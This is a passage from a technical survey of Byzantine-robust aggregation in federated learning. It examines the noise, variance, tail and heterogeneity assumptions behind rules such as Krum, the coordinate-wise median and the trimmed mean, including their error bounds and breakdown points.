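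The difference grows with the number of clients, because Krum's κ depends only on the share of malicious clients while η also depends on their number. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the limit is 0.39 using κ and 0.048 using η. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor than η was possible, and κ shows that it is for this version of Krum.

A run that fails Krum's original condition may therefore still meet the weaker one. The LiuBei measurements with f = 5 probably met neither, because the weaker limit for 18 clients is 0.325 and the estimated ratio is at least 0.92.

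Some restriction on noise is unavoidable for rules that use only one round at a time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that for every such rule, including Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, there is a problem on which some error remains however long training lasts. If the loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, there is still a problem on which the excess loss stays at least of order (f/n)σ²/μ, where σ² is now the total variance of a gradient estimate.

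Suppose that in each round a server receives updates from 100 clients, about 90 of them 0 and about 10 of them 10. One possibility is that the true gradient is 0 and ten malicious clients are sending the tens. Another is that every client is honest but has a one-in-ten chance of drawing a batch with a gradient of 10, so the true gradient is 1 and the standard deviation of the honest estimates is 3. A rule that uses only the current round's updates must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one of them.

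A server that keeps a record of earlier rounds can distinguish the two situations. In the first, the same ten clients send the tens every time, while in the second a different ten clients send them each round.

### Momentum on the clients

Client-side momentum provides this memory without the server keeping any records. Each client sends the running average m defined in the previous section, which gives weight β to the old average and 1 − β to the new gradient. If the true gradient stays the same over many rounds, the mean of m is the true gradient, and the noise variance is multiplied by (1 − β)/(1 + β). For β = 0.9 this factor is 1/19, so the noise-to-gradient ratio becomes about 4.4 times smaller, as it would with a batch 19 times as large. Averaging does not shrink the push of a malicious client that pushes in the same direction every round, so that client stands out more clearly.

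El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault say their method increases the variance but reduces the ratio of noise to gradient. It uses the usual form of momentum, m ← βm + g, without the factor 1 − β. With β = 0.9, the noise grows 2.3 times, while a steady gradient grows tenfold. Karimireddy and colleagues note that including the factor is equivalent to rescaling the step size.

Momentum helps only if successive gradients point in similar directions. When steps overshoot a narrow valley, the gradient can reverse in every round. Its contributions to m then mostly cancel, while the noise accumulates as before. In that extreme case, β = 0.9 makes the ratio of noise to gradient 4.4 times larger instead of smaller. As noted earlier, momentum also does not average out differences between clients' data.

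A fixed β also does not remove the problem near a stationary point. In the example of learning a mean, it reduces the distance within which the ratio is too high for Krum's condition from 0.955 to about 0.22, provided that w moves slowly.

Even so, momentum made a large difference in experiments. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault tested it in 736 configurations covering two attacks and six defences, and ran each configuration five times. When an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum always raised it again, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier with 25 clients, 5 or 11 of them malicious depending on the attack, and found that momentum generally improved all five rules they tested. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that momentum and a robust rule worked best together, and that either one alone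 performed poorly against some attacks.

Later theorems use momentum to drop the noise-to-gradient condition altogether. Karimireddy and colleagues assume only that the loss is smooth, that honest estimates are independent and correct on average, and that their total variance is at most some finite σ². The clients' data are identically distributed. The theorem ties β to the step size, as Ruan and colleagues' does. The average squared length of the gradient over T rounds then falls roughly as

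√( (σ²/T) (1/n + f/n) ).

This expression does not involve the size of the noise relative to the current gradient. A noisier system needs more rounds to reach the same accuracy, but it keeps its guarantee as the gradient shrinks. The f/n term does not shrink as more clients join if the proportion of malicious clients stays the same.

Unlike the single-round analysis of Krum, the theorem assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout training. If an attacker could control a different tenth of the clients in each round, the lower bound for memoryless rules would apply to every algorithm, and a client's history would not help predict its next update. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. This stops an attacker from returning under a new identity, but not from taking over a registered device halfway through training.

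The constants can also be large. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that centred clipping, a rule they propose, satisfies their definition of robustness for up to 10% malicious clients with a constant of 4,000. With 10% malicious clients, the rule's squared error could be as much as 400 times the mean squared distance between two honest updates. They did not try to optimise this constant, and the rule did well in their experiments.

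### Noise added for privacy

Some federated systems deliberately add noise to updates to provide differential privacy, which limits how much an update can reveal about the examples used to compute it. The strength of the guarantee depends on two small numbers, ε and δ. Replacing one example in a batch may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ, so smaller values mean stronger privacy.

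In the scheme that Guerraoui and colleagues analyse, gradients have a maximum length of G_max, which a client can enforce by shortening longer ones. Replacing one of the b examples then moves the batch average by at most 2G_max/b. To hide a change of that size, the client adds normally distributed noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

s = 2G_max √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε).

Over d parameters, this adds ds² to the variance of the update. If v is the variance from sampling, the noise-to-gradient ratio becomes

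√( v + 8dG_max² ln(1.25/δ)/(ε²b²) ) / ‖g‖.

The privacy noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so in a large model it can far exceed the sampling noise. But it falls faster than sampling noise as the batch grows, since doubling the batch size halves it.

Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that for ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, even MDA would need batches of more than 5,000 examples. That figure is essentially √d and omits the constants. With δ at one in a million and ε close to 1, the weakest privacy their analysis allows, the privacy noise is about 53,600/b times G_max. For 4 malicious clients among 20, Krum's original condition would then require a batch of more than 500,000 examples, and the weaker condition based on κ would require about 150,000. Both figures assume that the gradient is as long as clipping allows. A shorter gradient would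 require even larger batches.

They also tested a very small model, with 69 parameters, on a dataset of phishing websites. There were 11 clients, 5 of them malicious, and the server used MDA. With batches of 50, training succeeded under either the attack or the privacy noise alone, but MDA protected the model noticeably less well when the two were combined. Batches of 500 were large enough for training to succeed under both together, while with batches of 10 the privacy noise alone hampered training.

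The formula explains the trouble at a batch size of 50. For 11 clients and f = 5, MDA's limit on the ratio of noise to gradient is 0.42, but the privacy noise alone is at least 1.8 times the longest gradient that clipping allows. Averaging can tolerate that much noise because errors from many clients and rounds cancel, but malicious clients can use the noise to hide their attacks.

More recent methods relax the premises, but the noise still weakens their guarantees. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust rule with clipping and two layers of momentum. Its theorem assumes smoothness and sampling noise whose extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution's, but it does not require a low noise-to-gradient ratio or a limit on the length of gradients. The error bound still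 contains terms proportional to √d/ε, so the guarantee is weak for a large model with strong privacy.

### Who can check the ratio

A researcher who runs every client can measure the ratio directly, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis did. An operator can do the same before deployment by training on trusted machines with representative data. These runs should include simulated attacks, because the condition has to hold at the models that training would pass through under attack.

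Such a rehearsal has to estimate the length of the true gradient from noisy updates. With 16 honest updates, the expected squared length of their average is ‖g‖² + dσ²/16, so the estimated length tends to be too large and the estimated ratio too small. When the true gradient is zero, the estimated ratio is about 4 instead of infinity. This is still far above every limit for Krum or the median in this section, so the bias is very unlikely to make a failing system appear to pass.

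The ratio of noise to gradient length is harder to check in a live system. An honest client can estimate its own noise by splitting a batch in two and comparing the gradients of the halves. It can't determine the length of the true gradient from its own data, and the server estimates that length from the output of the aggregation rule. If the ratio is too high, malicious clients may have distorted that output, so the check relies on the property it is supposed to establish. Asking clients to report their noise levels does not solve this, because a malicious client can report whatever it likes. Karimireddy and colleagues make the same objection to defences that depend on clients' own statistics.

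Under differential privacy, the operator can sometimes show without measuring anything that the condition fails. The operator knows d, b, ε, δ and G_max, which determine the privacy noise, and the true gradient cannot be longer than G_max. If the noise is too large relative to a gradient of length G_max, the condition fails whatever data the clients hold. If the settings pass this test, the condition may still fail, because the true gradient may be far shorter than G_max.

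For an assurance argument, the theorems that use momentum are therefore a better basis than Krum's original condition. They assume a fixed upper limit on the variance, which an operator can impose by design. If honest clients clip each example's gradient to a norm of at most C before averaging, the variance of a batch average cannot exceed C²/b, whatever the data are. But clipping makes the gradients biased, which violates another assumption of the same theorems. Islamov and colleagues observe that most analyses of private training ignore this bias.

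## Bounded variance, skewness and tails behind the median and the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues also assumed a fixed limit on the variance of honest gradients when they analysed the coordinate-wise median, and they added premises about how often extreme values occur. No sample can confirm these premises, because a value too rare to appear in the sample can break them. Clipping can enforce only some of them.

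### What the theorems assume

Each client holds N examples, and in each round every honest client sends the exact average gradient over them. The theorems assume that the loss is smooth and that all the examples are independent draws from one distribution. They also restrict the distribution of the gradient on a single random example. Let X be that gradient's component for one parameter, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

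- Bounded variance, for the median: the variance of the gradient, summed over all parameters, is at most V².
- Bounded skewness, for the median: E|X − μ|³/σ³ is at most S for every parameter.
- Sub-exponential tails, for the trimmed mean: E exp(λ(X − μ)) is at most exp(v²λ²/2) for every parameter, whenever |λ| < 1/v.

The ratio in the second premise, called absolute skewness, is never below 1 and is about 1.6 even for a symmetric normal distribution. It is large when rare, extreme values account for most of the variance. Under the third premise, the probability of a value falls at least exponentially with its distance from the mean.

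These conditions must hold at every model in a bounded set of diameter D. Each client reuses the same N examples throughout training, so later models depend on those examples, and malicious clients who know the data can influence which models training produces. Yin and colleagues therefore prove their bounds for all models in the set at once.

The server can keep the model inside the set by moving it back whenever a step takes it outside, but a larger set usually means a larger V. In Yin and colleagues' regression example, with d inputs that are each −1 or 1 and measurement noise of variance σ², the variance of the gradient is (d − 1) times the squared distance from the best model, plus dσ². With 100 inputs, σ = 1 and models up to a distance of 10 from the best one, V has to be at least 100, although the standard deviation at the best model is only 10.

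### The error rates, term by term

If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, the final model lies within about 2Δ/λ of the best one. The table gives Δ without constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of parameters, and the trimmed mean discards the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values, where f̂ ≥ f.

| Rule | Order of Δ |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | V × ( f/(n√N) + √(d/(nN)) + S/N ) |
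| Trimmed mean | vd × ( f̂/(n√N) + 1/√(nN) ) |

"Best" here means best over the whole distribution, so the result covers new data as well as the training examples. For a non-convex loss, the theorem bounds the length of the gradient by √2·Δ in the round where it is smallest.

The first term in each row is the effect of malicious clients. Averaging N examples reduces the noise in an honest update by a factor of √N, and the attackers can shift the result by roughly the remaining noise multiplied by their share of the clients. For the trimmed mean, this term depends on f̂ instead of f, so an operator who trims more than necessary gets a weaker guarantee. The second term is sampling error, which shrinks as the total number of examples grows.

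The median's third term is a bias that exists even when nobody attacks. It shrinks only with more data per client, not with more clients. With 10,000 phones, 500 examples on each, 1% of the phones malicious, and d and S both equal to 1, the three terms in the median's bracket are about 0.00045, 0.00045 and 0.002. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of the order of the first two terms. The median matches that limit in its dependence on f, n and N only if each client holds at least about as many examples as there are clients.

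The median's theorem has another condition, which is easy to overlook:

f/n + √( d log(1 + nNL̂D)/(n − f) ) + 0.4748 S/√N < 1/2,

where L̂ measures the smoothness of the loss. The square root alone must be below 1/2, so there must be more than 4d honest clients, multiplied by the logarithm. A model with a million parameters would need millions of clients. An operator can check this without seeing any data, and most neural networks will fail it.

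Yin and colleagues' experiments do not meet this condition either. They trained a classifier with nearly 8,000 parameters on MNIST handwritten digits, using 40 clients, two of which had false labels. The median still reached 87.2% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for plain averaging and 88.0% without an attack, a result the theorem does not explain. The theorem for the trimmed mean, which reached 86.9%, has no such condition, but its error bound contains the factor d.

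The last term of the condition can also require many examples per client. Yin and colleagues prove that S is at most 480 in their regression example. If S were 480, each client would need more than 200,000 examples even if none were malicious. But the bound is very loose. At the best model, the gradient noise is normal and S is about 1.6, so three examples per client are enough to keep this term below 1/2.

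### Why the median needs a limit on skewness

Suppose a model with one parameter w is trained to learn the mean waiting time at a clinic. The gradient on a waiting time x is w − x, so training with the median brings w to the median of the clients' averages. Suppose also that waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so most waits are short and a few are long. If each client holds one example, w settles at 6.9 minutes, however many clients take part. With 10 examples per client it settles at about 9.67 minutes, and with 100 at about 9.97. The bias falls in proportion to 1/N, which matches the third term of the rate.

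The trimmed mean is also biased here. If it discards a tenth of the values at each end, the learned value from single examples is 8.3 minutes, because the long waits it drops are much further from the mean than the short ones. The f̂ term in the theorem accounts for this error.

The exponential distribution satisfies the skewness premise with S of about 2.4, yet the median differs from the mean by almost a third when N = 1. The premise limits how much data each client needs before the bias becomes small, but it does not by itself make the median accurate. Karimireddy and colleagues give a simpler case, in which an odd number of clients each send −1 or 1 with equal probability. The mean is 0 and the absolute skewness is 1, the lowest possible value, but the median is always −1 or 1.

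The density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1 violates the bounded-skewness premise. It has a mean of 1.5, a variance of 0.75 and a median of about 1.26, but its third moment is infinite, so no finite S bounds its skewness.

In a more realistic test on MNIST, Karimireddy and colleagues made half of the examples one digit, a quarter another, and so on. Gradients from the same digit resemble one another, and most of the updates came from the two most common digits. Models trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum learned only those two digits, even though no clients were malicious. The researchers think these rules may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly normal.

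### The cost of many parameters

V measures the combined noise in all the parameters. If d parameters each have independent noise with standard deviation 1, V is √d, and the first two terms of the median's rate are √d times as large as the best possible ones.

Part of this loss comes from looking at each parameter separately. For example, a model might have 10,000 parameters and a true gradient of 0, with 10% of a large number of clients malicious. Honest updates have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter, and every malicious client sends 1 in each. No single value looks unusual, and the malicious updates are about as long as the honest ones. The median moves by only 0.14 in each parameter, but over 10,000 parameters that adds up to an error of length 14. A rule that examined the direction in which all parameters increase together could separate the two groups, because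 along it the malicious updates lie at 100 and the honest ones are scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, analyse rules that use this kind of information. They drop the premises about skewness and sub-exponential tails, which they consider hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. Instead they assume only bounded covariance, meaning that the variance along any single direction is at most σ². Under this premise, the error of the median and the trimmed mean is of order

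σ√( (f/n)(d/N) + d²/(nN) ),

while the lower limit for any algorithm is of order

σ√( (f/n)(1/N) + d/(nN) ).

The ratio between them is √d, or 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. Even the lower limit is larger than under normal noise, because without any assumption about the tails it depends on the square root of the malicious share rather than the share itself. With 1% malicious clients, that makes the unavoidable error from the attack about ten times as large.

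Filtering, one of the rules that Zhu and colleagues recommend, removes the extra factor from the malicious term. The basic version takes computing time proportional to d³, which is impractical for a large network, though they say faster solvers would make it about as fast as the median. The server also needs σ² as an input to decide how much variation is suspicious, so an operator cannot justify the filter's setting without justifying a value for σ².

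The robustness coefficients κ given earlier do not contain d, but the error bounds still grow with d because κ multiplies the variance summed over all parameters, which increases with d.

### Whether a sample can confirm the bound

An operator might try to support a declared V by collecting representative examples and computing the variance of their gradients. Suppose the variance for one parameter is close to 1 in a sample of 10,000 examples. A second distribution could be identical except that one example in a million produces a gradient of a million. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such example, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from the first distribution. But the second distribution has a variance of about a million, and its mean is higher by 1. A larger sample would rule out this alternative, but not one with a rarer and larger value.

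Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, turned this argument into a general theorem about means. It applies to any family of distributions that includes every possible mean and all mixtures of its members, such as the distributions with finite variance. For any method of computing a finite confidence interval from a sample, the family contains distributions for which the probability that the interval contains the true mean is arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem also covers methods that decide during sampling whether to collect more data. According to *A More Robust t-Test* (2020), it holds even if all moments exist.

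Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, explains that the same reasoning applies to the variance and to the difference between the mean and the median. No upper bound computed from data has any guaranteed probability of being correct across the whole family. This affects both of the median's premises, since V bounds the variance and S is meant to control the distance between the median and the mean.

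A sample can still show that a declared bound is too low. In *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) split the sample into blocks, estimate the variance in each, and take the median of the estimates. For any distribution with finite variance, this median is, with high probability, at most ten times the true variance. If the median is 50, the true variance is very probably at least 5, so a declared bound of 2 is very probably too low. An upper bound on the true variance requires prior knowledge of how much of it comes from values of moderate size, and Hammouda and colleagues prove that this cannot be learned from the data alone.

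The construction works even with events that are only moderately rare. In a sample of 200, a group making up 1.5% of the population contributes three observations on average, but about one sample in twenty contains none. If that group accounts for most of the variance, those samples understate it. Hammouda and colleagues give catastrophic insurance claims and lost satellite connections in GPS positioning as natural examples. These are legitimate observations, so discarding them as outliers changes the quantity being estimated.

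The impossibility result applies to a population from which the operator has only a sample. A client can still compute the variance over its own stored examples by making a full pass over them. The theorems about loss on fixed training data use this variance, because the noise there comes from drawing random batches. A trusted client can therefore measure it exactly for one model, but the theorems require the bound at every model and do not cover examples outside the training set.

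### What a known range or clipping secures

Assuming a known range is one way around the impossibility result. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) uses this limit for experiments with bounded outcomes. The limit holds even when the sample is misleading. For example, 50 observations of an event that happens 1% of the time have about a 60% chance of containing no case, which would make the sample variance zero.

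A range is good evidence for a bound on the variance if it follows from how the data arise. At a clinic that closes after an hour, waiting times lie between 0 and 60 minutes, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 30 minutes. In a neural network, limiting the inputs does not by itself limit the gradients, because they also depend on the parameters.

Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length of C limits its variance to C², as described earlier. It also keeps each component between −C and C, which makes the component sub-exponential with v = C. Clipping therefore guarantees the bounded-variance premise and the trimmed mean's tail premise at every model, including models that nobody has tested. Both premises concern only honest clients, so they still hold if malicious clients don't clip.

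It does not ensure the bounded skewness that the median's premise requires. In a language model, some parameters may represent one rare word and have zero gradient on every example that lacks the word. If the word occurs in one example in 10,000, and the gradient component equals C on each of those examples, absolute skewness is about 100. Reducing C does not help, because skewness is a ratio and C cancels. If each client has fewer than about 6,900 examples, most clients have none containing the word, so the median gradient for those parameters is zero and the model learns nothing about the word. Adding noise of a known size to each gradient would limit the ratio by keeping σ away from zero, but it would also increase V.

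Clipping can cause substantial bias. In the clinic example, clipping each gradient at 10 minutes makes plain averaging settle at 8.4 minutes instead of 10. A threshold of 30 minutes gives 9.8 but raises the guaranteed limit on the variance ninefold. Unlike the median's bias, this bias does not shrink when clients have more data, so an argument that relies on clipping needs a separate limit on it. The bias depends on how much of the mean comes from gradients above the threshold, and bounding that from a sample requires some other premise about the tails.

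The server can also clip whole updates before it aggregates them. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that if the clipping threshold is fixed, the resulting rule is not (f,κ)-robust for any κ. When all the honest clients send the same vector, a robust rule must return it exactly, but if that vector is longer than the threshold, the server shortens it and returns a different vector.

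In one study's MNIST experiments with 15 clients, the best fixed clipping threshold depended on the heterogeneity, the attack and the number of malicious clients. When the clients' data were very different, a threshold of 2 was the best of those tested against three malicious clients, but its accuracy fell below 50% against four. The study proposes an adaptive method for n clients, f of them malicious, in which the server shortens the ⌊2f(n − f)/n⌋ longest updates to the length of the next longest. This raises κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f), or 0.25 with 10 malicious clients among 100. The method matched or beat the best fixed threshold in the study's tests, but its threshold changes with the updates, so it does not provide a fixed limit on the variance.

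### Heavy tails and weaker premises

Gradient noise has heavy tails when extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Karimireddy and colleagues cite evidence that heavy-tailed noise is common in deep learning, particularly with language tasks and imbalanced data. *Federated learning with heavy-tailed gradient noise and communication noise* (2026) describes a recent study whose extensive experiments found that differences between clients' data and multiple local training steps produce heavy-tailed noise. Both are typical of federated learning, so noise that does not look heavy-tailed when an operator shuffles the data among machines may have heavier tails after deployment.

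Some researchers replace bounded variance with a bound on a lower moment, assuming that E‖noise‖ᵖ is at most σᵖ for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2. When p is below 2, the variance can be infinite, and averaging N examples is guaranteed to reduce the noise only by a factor of order N^(1−1/p), instead of √N. For p = 1.5, averaging 1,000 examples reduces the noise by a factor of about 10, compared with about 32 when the variance is finite.

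Much of this work assumes that every client is honest. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that allows for malicious clients and may tolerate heavier tails. Honest clients send momentum, and the server applies a robust rule and rescales the result to a chosen length. An enormous gradient can therefore still affect the direction of a step, but not its length. The theorem assumes bounded variance, and its noise terms vanish as training continues. The paper also outlines how to extend the proof to a bounded p-th moment, but does not do so in full.

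Although some other recent theorems weaken the tail premise, Islamov and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian noise, with extremes about as rare as a normal distribution's. This restricts tails more than either bounded variance or Yin and colleagues' sub-exponential premise does.

A lower-moment premise is more plausible than bounded variance because it admits more distributions, but a sample cannot confirm it either. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes that an upper bound on a moment must be known in advance, because Bahadur and Savage showed that a mean cannot be estimated reliably without one. The operator still has to supply σ from outside the data, and also the moment order p if it is below 2.

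## How similar honest clients' data must be

Honest clients with different data send different updates even without noise, and every guarantee for such clients assumes some limit on these differences. Theorists have gradually weakened this assumption, but they have also proved that every algorithm needs it.

### Heterogeneity and sampling noise

Suppose that clients learn a mean, as in the earlier examples, so that the gradient on an example x is w − x. Half of the honest clients have data centred on 0 and half have data centred on 10, and each client's examples have a standard deviation of 1. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 100 reduces the variance of the noise in an update from 1 to 0.01, but the variance between the clients' exact gradients remains 25. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that larger batches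 prevent the failures of robust rules that come from noise, but not those that come from differences in data.

Theorems differ in what they count as heterogeneity between clients. Ruan and colleagues define a client's loss as an average over the distribution its data come from, so their heterogeneity premise concerns only the distributions. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues define the loss as an average over the examples the client has stored. Under this second definition, two clients with samples from the same distribution still have slightly different exact gradients. If each holds N examples and the gradient on a single example has variance V², the variance between clients is about V²/N. Shuffling data among machines therefore makes this kind of heterogeneity small but not zero. Giving each machine more examples shrinks it further, but does not remove differences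 between the distributions themselves.

### Ten clients and two explanations

A server receives ten numbers, seven 0s and three 10s, and is told that three of the senders are malicious. If the three that sent 10 are malicious, the honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 0. If three of those that sent 0 are malicious, the honest clients sent four 0s and three 10s, with a mean of 4.29 and a variance of 24.5. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any number it outputs is at least 2.14 away from the honest mean in one of them.

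An (f,κ)-robust rule must return 0, because the first case has no honest variance. Its squared error in the second case is therefore 18.4, three quarters of the honest variance, so κ is at least 3/4, which is the minimum f/(n − 2f) given earlier.

Records of past rounds help a server tell malicious clients from unlucky ones, but they do not help here, because the same clients send the same numbers in every round under either explanation. Inspecting individual updates does not help either, because in the second case the malicious clients send exactly what some honest clients send, which Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack. A server with trusted data could tell which explanation is true, and some methods score updates against such data, but Ruan and colleagues note that operators often have none.

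If the three clients send a million instead of 10, the unavoidable error grows to more than 200,000. A guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on the variance among honest clients, which rules out some of the possible explanations. With a limit of 12, no client that sent 10 can be honest, and the server can safely return 0. With a limit of 24.5, both original explanations remain possible, and so does the error of 2.14.

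Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the honest variance may be as large as G², then for every algorithm there is a learning problem on which the expected squared length of the final gradient is at least of order (f/n)G². This holds even for randomized algorithms and for any number of rounds.

### From identical distributions to (G,B)-dissimilarity

Let Qᵢ be the loss of honest client i, and Q the average loss of the n − f honest clients. The strongest premise is that all honest clients draw their data from one distribution. If each Qᵢ is an average over that distribution, ∇Qᵢ(θ) equals ∇Q(θ) for every honest client i and every model θ.

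The next premise allows differences up to a fixed limit, the same for every model:

(1/(n − f)) Σᵢ ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q(θ)‖² ≤ G² for all θ.

This uniform bound suits problems in which clients differ only in which w minimizes their loss. When they learn a mean, client i has the gradient w − mᵢ, where mᵢ is the mean of its own data, so the variance of the gradients across clients is the same for every w.

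The condition that the variance of honest clients' gradients is at most G² fails when the clients' losses curve at different rates, which happens even in least-squares regression with a single parameter. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest clients and no malicious ones. The loss on a data point with input x and target y is ½(θx − y)². One client holds x = 1, y = 0, and the other holds x = 0, y = 1. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the average is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4. The variance grows without limit as θ does, so no finite G satisfies the condition.

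Keeping the model within a bounded set restores the premise. If θ stays between −100 and 100, a G² of 2,500 is enough. But the error floor κG² then depends on the model in that set on which the clients disagree most, even though the two clients in this example agree completely at the optimum, θ = 0.

The convergence theorem described earlier relies on (G,B)-dissimilarity, which raises the limit on the variance to G² + B²‖∇Q(θ)‖², so the variance can grow with the average gradient. The uniform bound is the special case B = 0. In the two-client example, the variance θ²/4 equals the squared length of the average gradient, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1 for every θ.

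Ruan and colleagues explain G as the distance between the clients' individual optima and the common one, and B as the difference in scale between their gradients. At a stationary point the B term vanishes, so G² must be at least the variance of the honest gradients there. More than one pair can satisfy the condition. For θ between −100 and 100, the two-client example satisfies it with G² = 2,500 and B = 0, and also with G = 0 and B = 1. An operator must choose which pair to declare, and the resulting error bounds can differ greatly.

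When G = 0, the error floor disappears. This condition requires every honest client's gradient to be zero wherever the average gradient is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a sufficiently large model meets it, because such a model can fit all the clients' data at once. They prove that training can then get as close as desired to a stationary point despite malicious clients, provided B² is below n/(60cf), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. If a tenth of the clients are malicious and c = 1, B² must be below 1/6.

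They consider the condition realistic for modern deep learning, but it depends on the labels as well as the size of the model. If two hospitals label the same scan differently, no model of any size can fit both labels, so G is above zero.

### Redundancy

Gupta and Vaidya's *Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2020), which also introduced comparative gradient elimination, restricts where the losses have their minima instead of how far apart the gradients are. Its premise, 2f-redundancy, requires that any n − 2f or more of the honest clients, taken together, have the same minimisers as all n − f of them.

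The redundancy condition uses subgroups of n − 2f clients because any group of n − f clients contains at least n − 2f honest ones. If the server knows every client's loss, it can look for a group of n − f clients in which all subgroups of n − 2f have the same minimisers. The group of all honest clients qualifies, so the search succeeds. Any other group that qualifies contains a subgroup of n − 2f honest clients, which has the same minimisers as the whole group and, by redundancy, as all the honest clients together. Gupta and Vaidya proved that redundancy is also necessary for recovering the honest minimiser exactly.

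With ten clients and f = 3, any four of the seven honest clients must have their minimum at the same point as all seven. This holds if all seven sent 0. It fails if four sent 0 and three sent 10, because the minimum for those four is at 0 and the minimum for all seven is at 4.29.

For convex, differentiable losses with f of at least 1, redundancy implies that the common minimiser also minimises each honest client's own loss. At that point, the gradients of any n − 2f honest clients sum to zero. The sum is still zero when another honest client is added, so that client's gradient must be zero. Redundancy therefore requires the honest gradients to agree at the optimum, as (G,B)-dissimilarity with G = 0 does. It does not limit how they differ elsewhere, but it also requires every sufficiently large group of honest clients to be able to locate the optimum on its own. In the two-client regression,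 θ = 0 minimises both clients' losses, but the second client cannot help to locate the optimum because every other θ minimises its loss equally well.

Redundancy is plausible when many sensors measure the same quantity without error. When measurements are noisy or clients hold data from different patients, the minimisers of different groups rarely coincide, so Liu, Gupta and Vaidya later relaxed the condition to let them lie a small distance apart. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues credit the original work with showing that redundancy is needed, but point out that comparative gradient elimination can fail even when all clients hold similar data.

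### The breakdown point

An honest majority guarantees a bounded error under a uniform bound, but not under (G,B)-dissimilarity. Suppose a parameter w represents the name of a rare drug. Of 90 honest hospitals, 10 use the drug and have the loss ½(w − c)², while the other 80 never mention it in their records and have a gradient of zero. The average gradient is (w − c)/9, and the variance across hospitals is 8 times the square of that average, so (G,B)-dissimilarity holds with G = 0 and B² = 8.

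Now ten malicious clients join, making 100 in total. They behave like hospitals that use the drug, except that their loss is ½(w − c′)². The server receives ten updates that pull w towards c, ten that pull it towards c′ and eighty zeros. The server cannot determine which group of ten is honest, and both possibilities satisfy the premise. The attackers can place c′ arbitrarily far from c, so the error is unbounded even though 90 of the 100 clients are honest.

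If k of the honest clients have data relevant to a parameter and the rest have none, B² is (n − f − k)/k. The breakdown point 1/(2 + B²) then exceeds f/n exactly when k > f, so the honest clients with relevant data must outnumber the malicious clients.

For an average loss that curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

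f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G².

The corresponding lower limit on the squared length of the gradient is G²/4 times the same fraction. Their proof generalises the drug example by dividing the n clients into three groups:

- f clients with the loss (α/2)‖θ − z‖²,
- n − 2f clients with the loss (1/2K)‖θ‖²,
- f clients with the loss (α/2)‖θ‖².

Either the first group or the last is malicious. The average of the honest clients' losses has the same curvature in both cases, but its minimum is at 0 if the first group is malicious and between 0 and z if the last group is. Any model the algorithm returns must be at least half the distance between these minima from one of them, which gives a lower limit on the excess loss in that case.

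The rest of the proof consists of choosing α, K and z to make this limit as large as the premise allows. B restricts how much more steeply the small groups' losses may curve than the middle group's, and G restricts the length of z. When f/n is at least 1/(2 + B²), the restriction on curvature disappears and K can be arbitrarily large. The middle clients' losses become almost flat, like those of the hospitals that do not use the drug. Their gradients stay small even far from 0, so z can move farther from 0 without violating the restriction set by G, and the error grows without bound. When f/n is smaller, K has a maximum, and a suitable choice gives the formula above.

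If all the losses have the same curvature, B can be 0 and the construction becomes the ten-client example. The unavoidable squared error in that example, 4.59, is G²/4 × 3/4, where G² is the honest clients' variance, 24.5.

The table shows how the fraction grows for 100 clients, 10 of them malicious.

| B² | Breakdown point 1/(2 + B²) | Most malicious clients tolerable among 100 | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for f = 10 |
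|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 49 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.111 | 11 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 9 | no finite bound |

Most of the increase in the fraction comes just before the breakdown point. It reaches 10 at B² = 7.9, so an operator who declares a slightly low B² could underestimate the achievable error by a large factor. The table shows the best that any algorithm could do, and the limits on B² given earlier for actual rules are much lower.

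### Ill-conditioned problems

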